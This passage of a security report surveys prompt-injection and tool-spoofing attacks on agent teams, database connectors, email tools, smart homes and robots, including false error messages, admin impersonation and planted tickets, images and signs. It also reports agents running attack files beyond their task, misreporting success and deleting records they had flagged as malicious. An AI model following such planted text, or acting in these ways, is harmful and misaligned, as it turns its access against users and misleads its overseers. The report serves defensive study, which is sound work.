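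Older forms of indirect prompt injection succeeded against the same teams only 0 or 1 per cent of the time. Triedman and colleagues attribute the difference to the false error's resemblance to a progress report, which orchestrators use to decide what to do next. A typical injection instead contains an order to drop the task and do something else. A team that could not respond to errors would be safer from this attack but would give up whenever a file failed to open.

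The success rate also depended on how the attack was delivered. When a single page contained both the false error and the harmful program, the average rate in AutoGen fell to about 20 per cent. A screenshot of the text was more effective, with a success rate of 27 to 36 per cent.

None of the attacks altered an agent or its credentials. The file-reading agent was genuine and accurately reported what it had found, so its signature on the report would have been valid. The system could have caught the attack only by recording that the "error" came from the file, not from the computer.

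### Refusals that did not stop the team

One agent's refusal did not always protect the user. In one AutoGen run, the code-writing agent refused to produce the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it.

In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code, but told the orchestrator that it had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the program. Each agent saw only part of the history, and the orchestrator based its decision on a short status report that didn't mention the danger.

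One team of agents caused harm even though its task didn't involve an attack file. The agents described a harmless file as requested, then explored the folder, found one of the attack files and ran it.

### Why a better orchestrator could do more damage

Triedman and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could steal personal data through CrewAI. The agents had to collect details about the user from their stored information, download a program for sending the details, and then send them to the attacker. The researchers tested all four combinations of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the orchestrator and the specialists.

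| Attack | GPT-4o specialists: smaller → larger orchestrator | GPT-4o-mini specialists: smaller → larger orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control, from a local file | 30% → 68% | 48% → 70% |
| Data theft, from a local file | 23% → 37% | 42% → 65% |
| Remote control, from the web | 17% → 62% | 43% → 30% |
| Data theft, from the web | 18% → 27% | 3% → 18% |

The larger orchestrator completed more of the attacks in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was the web attack for remote control when the team used the smaller specialists. Giving the team better specialists had no consistent effect.

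The researchers' likely explanation is that a better orchestrator is more reliable at tasks with several steps, including harmful ones. A weak orchestrator may protect the user simply by failing partway through an attack. For example, if an attack had three steps, an orchestrator that got each step right 90 per cent of the time would finish 73 per cent of attacks, while one that got each step right 70 per cent of the time would finish only 34 per cent.

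Stronger models are not always easier to attack. In AutoGen, when every agent in a team used the same model, the web attack succeeded more often with GPT-4o-mini than with GPT-4o. A stronger model's better judgement can prevent an attack from starting, but if one does start, the model's better planning can help it finish. Models have improved at both judgement and planning since 2024, so we can't tell from these figures whether a team built on a late-2026 model would be easier or harder to attack.

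### "As requested by the admin"

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, November 2025) tests false claims of authority directly. The benchmark simulates teams of four agents in education, law, finance, health care and news. It contains 300 attack cases, 50 for each of six types of attack. The agents' 211 tools are artificial, so even the ones that represent harmful actions change nothing outside the simulation.

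In the impersonation test, the attacker adds a phrase such as "As requested by the admin" to a harmful request. The agents have no evidence for the claim, so they have to judge from the wording whether to believe it.

The researchers tested the attack on ten models, dating from 2023 to 2025, in three AutoGen arrangements. Its average success rate across the models was 78 per cent with a central orchestrator, 80 per cent when agents took turns in a fixed order and 82 per cent when each agent chose which one went next. Rates for individual models ranged from 40 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to 98 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, both in the fixed-order arrangement.

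A low success rate on harmful requests sometimes reflected failed attempts rather than refusals. Under the central orchestrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite completed 44 per cent of the harmful requests and tried but failed to complete the other 56 per cent. In the fixed-order arrangement, the same model refused 60 per cent of them.

Kavathekar and colleagues attribute the high rates to agents prioritizing apparent authorities. That is plausible, but the main results don't include the same requests without the false claim, so they don't show how much the claim raised the rates. The agents often obeyed openly harmful requests in other tests too. One agent flagged an order to delete all quiz records as possibly malicious and then deleted them.

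The attacker in this test writes to the team as its user, so the team could ignore the phrase and check who has signed in. That check becomes harder after several handovers, when an agent may receive only another agent's statement that the administrator has approved. The other agent may be genuine and may treat the statement as true.

### When a member of the team is hostile

TAMAS also includes agents that an attacker has altered by adding hostile instructions to their setup. When one agent disrupted the work with false or irrelevant output, the attack succeeded in about 44 to 47 per cent of cases, depending on how the agents were arranged. These agents would have passed an identity check, since they were real members of the team.

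Several hostile agents working together seemed less dangerous, with average success between about 3 and 13 per cent. This is partly due to the scoring, because in several cases one agent completed its harmful task but its partner failed, which lowered the score even though some harm had occurred.

The team's arrangement had a clearer effect on indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in outside content. These attacks succeeded in 27 per cent of cases on average with AutoGen's central orchestrator and in 56 per cent when agents took turns. An orchestrator that keeps a plan may detect when a specialist's output departs from it. But Kavathekar and colleagues warn that the orchestrator is also a single point of failure, because an attacker who misleads it can direct the whole team.

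CrewAI's teams got higher average safety scores than AutoGen's. Kavathekar and colleagues attribute this to CrewAI assigning tasks to agents at the start instead of during the work, which would give planted text fewer chances to redirect a task. Much of the difference comes from one model, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 77 and 91 out of 100 in the two CrewAI arrangements, largely because it refused so often. The other six models tested in both frameworks averaged 30.5 with CrewAI's central orchestrator and 30.9 with AutoGen's. Without an orchestrator, the same six averaged 26.7 in CrewAI and 21.3 in AutoGen's fixed-order arrangement, so assigning tasks in advance may still help those teams.

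## Databases and email misused through planted text and false tools

In the ServiceNow test, the person who planted the ticket already had an account. Most companies also let strangers write to their support desk. If an employee's AI agent reads those messages and can query the company's database, a stranger can plant a ticket in the same way. The agent uses its own broad access to fetch private records and posts them in a reply the attacker can read.

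An attacker can also publish a fake tool under a name that people trust and wait for them to connect it to their agents.

### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase provides databases for software developers. It also supplies a connector, called a server in MCP, that gives an agent tools for working with a Supabase database. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Simon Willison (2025) describes how researchers at General Analysis used this connector against its user.

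In their scenario, a developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. In one ticket, an attacker has asked the agent to read a private table of access tokens and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. The agent reads the tokens with one database call and writes them into the ticket with another. The attacker then opens the ticket and copies them.

The database had row-level security, a set of rules on which rows each user may see, but the agent connected through a powerful account that was exempt from them. The agent was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

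This was a demonstration, not a theft from a real company. Supabase replied on 16 September in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It accepted that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards could expose private data, but denied that MCP bypasses row-level security. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the database did enforce its rules, but those rules exempted the account the agent was using.

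In its reply, Supabase admitted that its earlier measures had reduced the risk without eliminating it. It had wrapped query results in warnings that told the model not to follow commands in the data, tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to mislead, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. The post's author had at first wanted to dispute the set-up, which no security team would approve, but conceded that many people now build software alone, with an AI assistant and directly on the live database.

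Supabase mainly advised developers never to connect an agent to live data. It also advised them to leave manual approval of tool calls turned on, but warned that people tire of approving calls and that part of a call may be off the screen.

Supabase has since begun to host the connector itself. In its setup guide, it now uses the same kind of ticket attack as its example and admits that the warning text is "not foolproof". It recommends a read-only mode, but developers who connect through the basic address have to switch it on.

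### Three systems, three kinds of damage

*Pwning Agentic AI Part II* (2026), from the security company TrendAI, demonstrates attacks on three systems that the company's researchers built to resemble commercial ones. In each, the researchers planted text in material that the agent had to read, and the agent then carried out the attack with its own tools and credentials.

The first system was a support agent whose connector was supposed to give it read-only access to the database. A ticket led the agent, in two tool calls, to read every access token, session token and key in one table and write them into the comments that customers could see.

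The agent could write to the database because of an old flaw in the connector. The connector opened a read-only transaction, a mode in which the database rejects changes, and then passed on the agent's query without checking it. A query could therefore include one command that ended the read-only mode and another that made the change. Datadog had disclosed the flaw in August 2025, a month after the connector's code was retired, but a packaged copy with more than 100,000 downloads stayed on Docker Hub, a public software library, until early 2026, when Docker removed it after TrendAI reported the problem.

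TrendAI considers the flaw nearly harmless without an agent, since no employee would type such a query by accident. The agent made the flaw reachable from a stranger's ticket. But TrendAI's conclusion that the attacks violated no policies doesn't fit this case, because the owner had chosen a read-only connector and the agent wrote to the database anyway. TrendAI also doesn't explain how the agent was meant to post replies to customers, which was part of its job, without writing to the database. If it had another way to reply, the attacker might not have needed the flaw.

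The second system sorted support tickets by urgency, running unsupervised on a schedule. Its agent had ordinary write access, which it needed to record each ticket's priority. An attacker's ticket led the agent to encrypt every customer's email address, using the database's own encryption functions and a passphrase the attacker chose. The agent then assigned the ticket a priority as usual. Because it had standing instructions not to explain database operations, the operator saw only a reassuring final sentence.

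The result resembled ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the victim pays, although nobody had installed any software. Customers could no longer sign in by email or reset their passwords. The victim might recover the passphrase from the database's log of changes. Managed database services usually keep this log for several days, but a busy database that a company runs itself may overwrite it within minutes or hours.

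TrendAI needed seven versions of the ticket to get a reliable attack, and wrote them with help from ChatGPT, which at first refused. The attack then worked on six models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. All six are well behind the models of late 2026. TrendAI expects newer models to refuse particular wordings more often, but argues that the weakness will remain as long as an agent reads strangers' text and has powerful tools.

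The third system checked passports for a bank or similar firm. A customer uploaded an image, software converted it to text, and an agent extracted the name, date of birth and other fields and saved them in a database. The customer then saw the fields on a page and confirmed them.

TrendAI hid a note, worded as an audit remark about an incomplete record, in the passport image. The agent treated the note as part of its task. It looked up other customers' recent passports and copied their details into the issuing authority field of the attacker's own record. The confirmation page then showed those details to the attacker. The note did not name any tools, and the agent worked out which ones to use.

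To find out how widely this works, TrendAI tried 200 machine-written notes on each of 13 models, for a total of 2,600 runs. Most major vendors had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data in response to at least one note. A vendor would count even if only one in hundreds of attempts leaked part of the data, so the result shows that the problem is widespread but gives little indication of how often an attack would succeed.

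### Why nothing raised an alarm

TrendAI explains why three common database defences would miss these attacks. A web application firewall searches incoming traffic for known signs of attack, such as fragments of database code in a form, but the tickets and the passport contained ordinary prose. A sandbox restricts what a program can do on its computer, but the agent only called tools that the sandbox allowed. Role-based permissions limit which tables each account can read or change, and the agent's account was allowed to use the tables involved. The audit log would also list the agent's account, not the attacker.

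TrendAI does not report testing the attacks against any firewall or monitoring product, so this argument rests on how such products work. It is convincing for the firewall and the sandbox, because neither can distinguish a permitted query that serves the company from one that serves the author of a ticket.

It is less convincing for permissions, which failed because they were too broad. An agent that sorts tickets needs to change one column in the ticket table. If its account had been limited to that column, the database would have blocked it from encrypting the customers' email addresses. The passport agent needed to add a record but had no need to read everyone else's. TrendAI itself says the root cause is the gap between what the customer may do and what the agent may do.

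Protection also depends on where the read-only rule is set. In TrendAI's first system, the connector imposed the rule on an account that could otherwise write, so escaping the rule was enough to make changes. Supabase's read-only mode runs queries as a database user without permission to write. The same trick should fail there because the database would still reject the change after the transaction had ended.

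### Permitted steps that add up to a leak

Narrow permissions cannot prevent every attack, because some jobs need a dangerous combination of tools. In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical attack that tricks an agent into exporting sensitive data to a temporary file and then emailing the file. Companies export data for backups and reports and email files every day, so the harm comes from sending that particular file to that address.

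A system that checks each call separately has no reason to stop either one. The export leaves the data inside the company, and the email comes from an account that is allowed to send attachments. The mail service has no record of where the attachment's contents came from. To detect the leak, a system would have to track the data from the export to the email.

A company also cannot simply ban exporting a file and then emailing it, because an agent takes the same steps to send the accountant a monthly report. Reviewing every sequence of calls in advance is impractical too. An agent with 20 tools has 400 possible sequences of two calls and 8,000 of three, even ignoring the data in each call. Some defences therefore check each call against the steps before it.

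The Supabase and passport attacks had the same structure. Reading a table and adding a row were both routine, but the data leaked because the second call wrote the first call's results where the attacker could see them.

### Three conditions for a leak

A simpler way to judge the risk is to look at what the agent's tools make possible together. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads text an attacker can influence, and can send information out. This combination is usually called the "lethal trifecta".

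| System | Private data | Untrusted text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supabase demonstration | Table of access tokens | Customer's ticket | New message in the ticket |
| TrendAI's support agent | Table of tokens and keys | Customer's ticket | Comment that the customer can see |
| TrendAI's passport checker | Other customers' passport details | Hidden note in a passport image | Attacker's confirmation page |
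| Abaev and colleagues' hypothetical assistant | Company files | Document with planted text | Email |

Removing any one of the three stops the leak. If the Supabase developer had connected the agent to a test database with invented records, the agent would still have followed the attacker's instructions, but the tokens it published would have been worthless. If the passport agent had been unable to read other customers' records, it could not have copied them.

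Removing the untrusted text would also work, but it is often the hardest element to give up. An agent that received only the number and date of each ticket would never see the planted passage, but it could not answer the customer. Supabase suggests a compromise for companies that control the whole system, in which one model without tools reads the untrusted text and a second model, which has the tools, never reads it directly.

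The third option is to stop stolen data from getting out. In the Supabase case, read-only mode would have let the agent read the tokens but not add them to the ticket. For the passport checker, the company could have restricted the issuing authority field to the names of real authorities, so the stolen details would have been rejected.

A way to send stolen data out is easy to overlook, however. Willison points out that any tool that can load a web page or an image can put the data in the address it requests, and that a link for the user to click can also carry it. A read-only database connector therefore offers little protection if the same agent also has a web browser. MCP makes this mistake more likely because it encourages people to combine tools from different makers. Supabase's connector supplied the private data, the untrusted text and the way to send data out by itself, but each can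 also come from a different connector, in which case none of the makers can see the whole combination.

Willison is sceptical of products that claim to filter out planted instructions, and considers a 95 per cent success rate a failing grade in security. An attacker may need only one ticket to pass such a filter, and would expect about five to pass after filing a hundred with different wording.

The three conditions apply only to leaks. TrendAI's ticket sorter encrypted the email addresses without sending anything to the attacker. The attack required only that the sorter read untrusted text and be able to change important data, so blocking all outgoing messages would not have prevented it.

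Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, found a similar split in a medical application that writes patient reports. Kearns redesigned it so that each agent had only the tools its task required, and tested the old and new versions with five models. Attacks that went beyond the task, such as disclosing data or abusing tools, succeeded in 21.7 per cent of trials before the redesign and 2.5 per cent after. No patient record leaked from the new version. The redesign changed several things at once, so narrower access may not be the only cause of the drop.

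Attacks that changed the diagnosis in the report still worked, and made up 32 of the 35 successful attacks on the new version. The attacker needed neither private data nor a way to send it out, because writing a diagnosis was already the agent's job and the attack only had to make that diagnosis wrong.

### Tools under a false name

In all these cases the tools were genuine. Developers usually connect an agent to a service by downloading a connector from a public registry such as npm, where anyone can publish a package under any name that isn't taken. The agent then relies on the connector's description of its tools and its reports of what they did.

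An attacker can pass off a false tool by giving it a name that people or programs will confuse with the real one, a technique called name collision. npm lets an organisation put its own name in front of a package's name, and Supabase's connector has such a prefix. In June 2026 someone published a package with the same name but no prefix. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-5485* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, anyone who left out the prefix got this package instead. AI coding agents can also leave out the prefix when they install tools for themselves.

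The package sent the computer's name, its operating system and the current folder to an outside address. The entry classifies it as malicious, but its purpose is unclear. The address contained the word "canary", a common term for a test signal, so the publisher may only have been measuring how often people made the mistake.

Tool names can also collide inside an agent. If two connectors each offer a tool called "send email", the model has little besides their descriptions to help it choose between them, and an attacker can write a description that makes the false tool look like the better choice.

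The other way is to change a tool after the user has approved it. People usually examine a connector only when they install it, but its maker can later alter the code or the description. Kearns notes that a list of allowed tools does not reveal such a change, because the tool's name stays the same. The remedy is pinning, in which the system records the exact version or definition that the user approved and rejects any other.

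### The Postmark connector

In September 2025 a real attacker used both methods. Companies use Postmark to send emails such as receipts and password resets from their software. Postmark had published the code of its MCP connector on GitHub but, as it later confirmed, never on npm, so the name "postmark-mcp" was free there. A developer with no connection to the company copied the official code and published it on npm under that name on 15 September.

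The early versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added a single line that blind-copied the developer on every email an agent sent through the connector. Recipients could not see that the developer had received a copy.

The agent could not see the extra address either, because the connector's code added it after the model had supplied the recipient, subject and text. Postmark's servers accepted the message because it arrived with the customer's valid credentials, and the connector correctly reported that it had sent the email. The attacker needed only Postmark's name to get victims to send their mail through a false tool and, as in the Drift thefts, used no planted text.

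The security company Koi discovered the extra line when its software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. Koi contacted the developer, who did not answer but deleted the package from npm. That prevented new installations, but copies already in use would keep forwarding email until their owners removed them.

Koi presented the case as a betrayal of trust built up over many versions, and warned that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. But the timeline in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* shows that this one had been available for about two days. The developer had published versions in quick succession during that time, which made the package look older and better maintained than it was.

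### How many emails the attacker received

No account of the case names a victim or counts the copied messages. The only published estimate is from Koi, which calls it a guess. It assumes that 20 per cent of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gives 300 organisations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the developer would have received 3,000 to 15,000 copies a day.

The starting figure is probably much too high. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total over the package's whole life, and not every download came from a user. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that the registry's count includes downloads by build servers, copying services and robots that download every package for analysis.

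In *Download pumping*, the security company Tenable reports that it published test packages nobody had any reason to use, and each new version attracted roughly 100 to 150 automated downloads. The false connector's version numbers ran from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18. If the developer published all 19 versions, automated downloads alone could account for 1,900 to 2,850, more than the connector's total. Tenable's tests are more recent and did not include this package, so the comparison is rough, but the number of real users may have been far below 300.

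The connector copied whole messages, so even a few users could have lost a great deal. Postmark advised anyone who had used the connector to replace all passwords and keys they had emailed in that period.

Tenable recommends waiting three or four days before installing any new package or version, since security companies usually find malicious ones within a couple of days. That might have been too short a wait here, because the package disappeared from npm by 25 September, up to eight days after the harmful version appeared. Pinning the version would have protected people who had installed an early one, but anyone who first installed the package after 17 September would have pinned the harmful one. Checking Postmark's list of official tools would have protected both groups, because the npm package was not on it.

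## Smart homes and robots moved by planted instructions

The agents in the last section read and changed records, but a home assistant or a robot can also operate actuators, devices that turn a command into a physical effect, such as a window motor, a boiler or a gripper. Researchers have used planted text to make an assistant open the windows of a real flat, and to make a model steering a small robotic car tell the car to move towards an obstacle. These were demonstrations, and much of the other evidence comes from simulators.

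### What changes when the tool moves something

The owner of a database can often restore a deleted record from a backup, but a robot that breaks a mug can't undo the damage. Even a reversible action can have lasting consequences. A resident can close a window that an agent opened, but a burglar may already have climbed through it.

Whether a command is safe also depends on when the robot carries it out. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, gives the example of a command to move forward, which is safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person. A filter that checks only the words of the command cannot tell these situations apart. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026), an analysis without experiments, adds that an attacker can record a valid command and resend it when it is no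 longer safe. If the attacker jams the radio link instead, a robot without a fail-safe may continue its last action indefinitely.

A robot that can read the labels, notices and signs around it can receive a prompt injection from a printed sheet of paper. *RIPA* (2026), a study of such attacks on robots, counts anyone who can place or replace a label on an object as a potential attacker. That person doesn't need an account or a network connection.

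Robots are harder to attack than chatbots in one respect, because the planted text has to produce commands that the machine can carry out. According to Huang and colleagues' survey, many tricks that work on chatbots fail on robots because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call functions that do not exist.

### Calendar invitations that opened the windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistant through its web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant. To attack a home, they sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions planted in its title. Many people's calendars add such events automatically.

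The planted title had no effect until the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini's calendar agent fetched the event titles, including the planted one, and passed them to the orchestrator. The planted title contained an instruction to wait for an everyday reply such as "thanks". When the victim typed one, the orchestrator called the Google Home agent, which opened the windows.

Google had tried to prevent one agent from triggering another. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent's working context stayed private. But the orchestrator had to read the calendar agent's answer to reply to the user, and that answer contained the attacker's instruction. The calendar agent could not control the windows, so the attacker used it to reach an agent that could.

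The researchers ran the experiments on their own accounts and in their own surroundings. Besides opening the windows, they switched on a boiler and the lights. Other attacks deleted calendar events, revealed the victim's approximate location and streamed video from the victim's phone through Zoom.

Nassi and colleagues count 14 attack scenarios. They took one, disinformation, from an earlier blog post, and they describe another, a self-spreading worm, as something an attacker could build from the data theft they had shown. They rated each scenario by combining its possible harm with how easy it was to carry out, and concluded that 73 per cent of the threats posed a high to critical risk. Their text places ten of the 14 in that range, which is 71 per cent. A figure of 73 per cent matches 11 out of 15, so they may have counted video streaming twice, since they delivered that attack both by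 invitation and by email.

The paper rates opening the windows as one of four critical threats, and operating the boiler or the lights as high. Opening the windows gets the top rating because someone could photograph the resident through them, violating their privacy. On the paper's scale, the risk of burglary alone would have been rated "very high", one step lower.

Nearly every attack also scored as "very likely", because it required only a laptop, the victim's email address and less than a day of preparation. That score reflects how easy an attack is to attempt and doesn't measure how often Gemini followed the planted text.

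Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks on 22 February 2025. In a statement they received in June, Google listed three changes: more requests for the user's confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that look for planted instructions. Google said it had introduced them for all users before the paper came out. It also called the techniques "theoretical", although an attack using them had opened a window.

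Asking for confirmation should help here, as it would have with the planted ticket at ServiceNow, because the request goes to the real user, who asked only about meetings.

The researchers also recalculated the risks assuming an assistant had five defences, one of which reruns the request without the outside data and asks the user to confirm if the results differ. The ratings fell to between very low and medium, with the windows at medium. The researchers estimated these ratings without rerunning the attacks, and small changes in the scoring could alter them. The defended attacks score 1.17 for likelihood, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". That score is the average of six factors, and one more point on any of the five that are below their maximum would raise the rating for the windows from medium to high.

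### Planted instructions in a simulated kitchen

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, August 2026) measured how often planted instructions succeed against household robots. All 252 runs took place in a virtual kitchen in the AI2-THOR simulator.

A research system called LLaMAR controlled the robots using GPT-4o-mini, a language model from 2024, in three roles. A planner split the job into smaller tasks, an actor chose each robot's next action, and a verifier judged which tasks were complete. A conventional program checked the simulator's records to determine what had happened, so the planted text could not distort the results.

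In the main task, a robot had 30 steps to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. Without an attack, it finished in seven runs out of ten. The attacker wanted it either to break a mug and an egg, or to pick up a knife, open the microwave, put the knife inside and close the door.

The researchers planted text either in the robot's task, as an attacker might by corrupting a task queue, or in its observations, as if the robot had read a notice on the counter. They also varied the wording, from a bare order to a false safety warning about contaminated objects.

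| Wording of the planted text | Mug and egg, text in observations | Mug and egg, text in task | Knife in microwave, text in observations | Knife in microwave, text in task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare order | 20% | 50% | not tested | not tested |
| False system override | 50% | 50% | 25% | 35% |
| False safety notice | 70% | 60% | 15% | 40% |
| List of robot commands | 70% | 60% | 5% | 60% |

Each figure is the average share of the attacker's actions that the robot completed over five runs. A result of 50 per cent for the mug and egg can therefore mean that the robot broke one of them in every run.

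The text's location made little difference to the two breakages, except that the robot mostly ignored a bare order among its observations. Location mattered far more for the knife attack, where the robot completed 45 per cent of the steps across the three wordings tested when the text was in its task, and 15 per cent when it was in its observations.

Nagaraja and colleagues explain that text in the task reaches all three roles, so the planner builds the attack into the plan, while text in the observations reaches only the actor, which has trouble keeping a four-step sequence going. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because in later runs with two robots the planner picked up a planted observation and added breaking the mug to the list of tasks.

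The study sorts its first 80 runs by outcome. In 55 per cent, the attack succeeded and the robot failed at its own job, which the study calls a "full hijack". In 12.5 per cent, the attack succeeded and the robot also finished its job. In 25 per cent, neither happened, and in 7.5 per cent, the robot resisted the attack and finished its job. "Full hijack" is too strong a label, because it must include attacks that the robot only partly carried out. In the knife tests, 19 of the 30 runs count as successful attacks, but the robot completed only 30 per cent of the steps on average. If all 19 runs had reached the end of the sequence, the average would have been at least 63 per cent.

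A different kind of message falsely reported that the fridge was leaking and told the robot to put the food in the bin instead. The robot put nothing in the fridge in any of the ten runs, and in nine of them it did not carry out the new instruction either.

The researchers also tested a task that required the mug, in which the robot had to put it in the fridge with a plate and a bowl. The robot broke the mug in 19 of 20 runs, always before trying to put it away, which made the task impossible to finish. When the false safety notice was among its observations, the robot returned to work in all five runs and stored the plate and the bowl.

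### One notice, several robots

LLaMAR can control several robots with one model. Its actor receives one text listing every robot's observations in a fixed order and chooses all their actions in one reply. This helps the robots coordinate, but it also lets a notice that one robot sees affect the others.

In a test with two robots, Nagaraja and colleagues planted the false safety notice in the first robot's observations. The second robot, whose observations did not contain the notice, took part in the attack in all five runs and did most of the damage. When the notice appeared only in the second robot's observations, the first robot never took part. With three robots, each of the other two took part in 60 per cent of runs when the first robot saw the notice, and neither took part when the last robot saw it.

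The effect of the order is consistent across these tests, but its cause is unknown. The study's explanation is that the model has already chosen the first robot's action when it reaches the second robot's observations. That cannot be right, because a language model processes the whole text before it produces any of its reply.

Teams also did their assigned job while carrying out the attack more often than single robots did, in 13 of 30 attacks (43 per cent) compared with 12.5 per cent of the first 80 runs with one robot. In those runs, an owner who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would not have noticed anything wrong.

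The researchers then gave each robot its own call to the model. The second robot had taken part in three runs out of five and now took part in none, and the share of the attack completed fell from 90 to 50 per cent. The remaining damage came from the first robot, which still saw the notice. The robots also still shared a memory. A new notice exploited this by describing breaking the egg as a way to protect the food, which led the second robot to break it in one run out of five.

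Small differences in these results mean little, because most conditions had only five runs. For example, the same attack on the first of two robots also drew in the second robot in all five runs of one series, but in three of five in another.

### What a simulator cannot show

The simulated knife in the microwave caused no fire, and no one was in the kitchen. The study measures whether the model chose harmful actions and whether the simulator accepted them. The danger is an inference from those results.

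LLaMAR cannot recognise text in images, so Nagaraja and colleagues typed the words of the planted notices directly into the robots' observations. A real camera might capture a notice from a bad angle or miss it, so they describe their success rates as an upper bound.

The simulator also makes physical work easy. Nearly every harmful action the model attempted succeeded, whereas a real gripper might drop the knife or fail to open the door. In another task, the simulator let a robot slice an egg it had already broken. In one set of attacks, the robot therefore completed 90 per cent of the slicing on average, although the broken egg should have limited it to three of the four items, or 75 per cent.

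Tests on physical machines are less common. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) tested a defence against planted instructions on a mobile robot with a camera and a laser scanner, and describes its results as the first evidence that simulated and real results agree under attack. This is encouraging for simulated studies of navigation, but the agreement may not extend to tasks such as handling a knife or an egg, which involve forces and mistakes that driving around a room does not.

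### Misleading signs for drones and cars

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested the step that the kitchen study left out, in which a model reads the planted text in a camera image. They designed signs to mislead vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as words. They used two such models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL 2.5, which anyone can download.

The method searches for wording and colours that work across many images, because an attacker does not know exactly what the camera will capture. The attacker can try signs on the model beforehand and knows the instructions the vehicle's designers gave the model, but has no access to the vehicle.

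The drone tests were all simulations. In one, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, one clear and one with debris on it. Without a sign, it always chose the clear roof. When the researchers put up a sign marking the other roof as safe, the drone chose that one in 92 per cent of flights. Another test involved a simple form of impersonation. A drone was looking for a police car, and the attacker put police lettering on a civilian car. GPT-4o mistook the civilian car for the police car in 92 per cent of the images.

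In the real-world test, the researchers put a small robotic car behind another one, so the correct command was to stop. They then taped up printed signs with instructions to proceed.

| Position of the sign | GPT-4o orders the car forward | InternVL orders the car forward |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4% | 17% |
| On the car in front | 88% | 54% |
| Beside the route | 93% | 42% |

The researchers scored the models on photographs taken from the car's position under different lighting, so the percentages refer to wrong commands, not collisions. Even without a sign, InternVL directed the car into the obstacle about one time in six. GPT-4o's better reading ability may have made it easier to mislead. In one explanation, it wrote that the car might crash if it moved forward, but it took the sign as evidence that continuing was safe.

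A hastily written sign would often fail. In the landing test, the best wording in plain black and white fooled GPT-4o in about 26 per cent of images, compared with 73 per cent when the researchers also optimised the colours. Signs with good colours but badly chosen words fooled it in only 6 per cent. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in examples with street scenes, so passers-by might not understand a sign that affects the model.

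Both models are now old and had no special training for driving, so the results do not show how a commercial self-driving car would respond. But any model would face the same difficulty, because a car on a public road may have to obey a stranger holding a sign at roadworks, whereas a smart speaker can accept orders only from members of the household. Burbano and colleagues conclude that checking who gave an instruction is not enough in open places, and that the machine also has to judge whether the instruction suits its situation.

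### An attacker between the robot and its model

Many robots are too small to run a large language model, so they send their sensor readings to a model on a remote server and receive commands in return. An attacker who controls the connection can impersonate the robot or the server without planting an instruction in the robot's surroundings.

Shaikh, Varol and Virkki (2025), in *From Prompts to Motors*, showed both forms of the attack with a vacuum robot that relies on a remote model. In the first, the attacker alters the data the robot sends to the model, for example by removing an obstacle, so the model makes a decision that would be sensible only if the data were accurate. In the second, the attacker alters the model's reply, changing an order to stop cleaning into an order to continue. The model's safety training can't prevent the second attack, because the model's reply was correct before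 the attacker changed it.

An attacker can also replace the model. In their threat analysis, Nagaraja and colleagues describe how an attacker could tamper with the system that translates internet names into addresses, or with the certificates that identify servers, so that the robot's software connects to the attacker's server. That server can then return dangerous plans in the expected format. In the architecture they analyse, nothing between the model and the motors independently checks whether a plan is safe.

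An encrypted connection that properly verifies the server should stop most of this, but it would not protect against a false sign. The connections inside a robot also need protection. *RIPA* notes that ROS 2, widely used robot software, commonly runs without authentication or encryption between its parts, so a compromised program on the same network can send messages as if it were a sensor.

The robots considered in the analysis keep no logs that would reveal tampering, and the remote model does not sign its answers. So after an accident, an investigator could not establish whether a dangerous movement began with the operator, the model, a sensor or someone on the network.

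### Compared with ordinary hijacking

Attackers could take over connected devices long before the devices had language models. Fortune (2026) reported on Sammy Azdoufal, who gained access to about 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners. Access on that scale does not require planted instructions. *SoK* (2026), a review of robot security, describes an attack called Net-GPT, in which the attacker uses their own language model to write convincing messages between a robot and its remote control station and so keep control of a hijacked session.

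*Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (2026) examined Reachy Mini Lite, a desktop robot that talks to people. When its owner starts the robot's app with the web interface switched on, any device that can reach it over the network can change the robot's settings without a password. An attacker can replace the standing instructions that the app sends to the language model, and the change can persist across conversations without the owner being notified. The missing password is an ordinary security flaw that a login would fix, but because the robot uses a language model, an intruder can exploit the flaw to change how it talks to people.

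The model does not make the machine more powerful. A hijacker who controls a robot directly can use the same motors, and more reliably, because there is no model that might fail to follow the order or make an error partway through. The number of machines that planted text can reach depends on where it is placed. A sign affects only the machines that pass it, while an attacker can send a calendar invitation to thousands of people with little extra effort.

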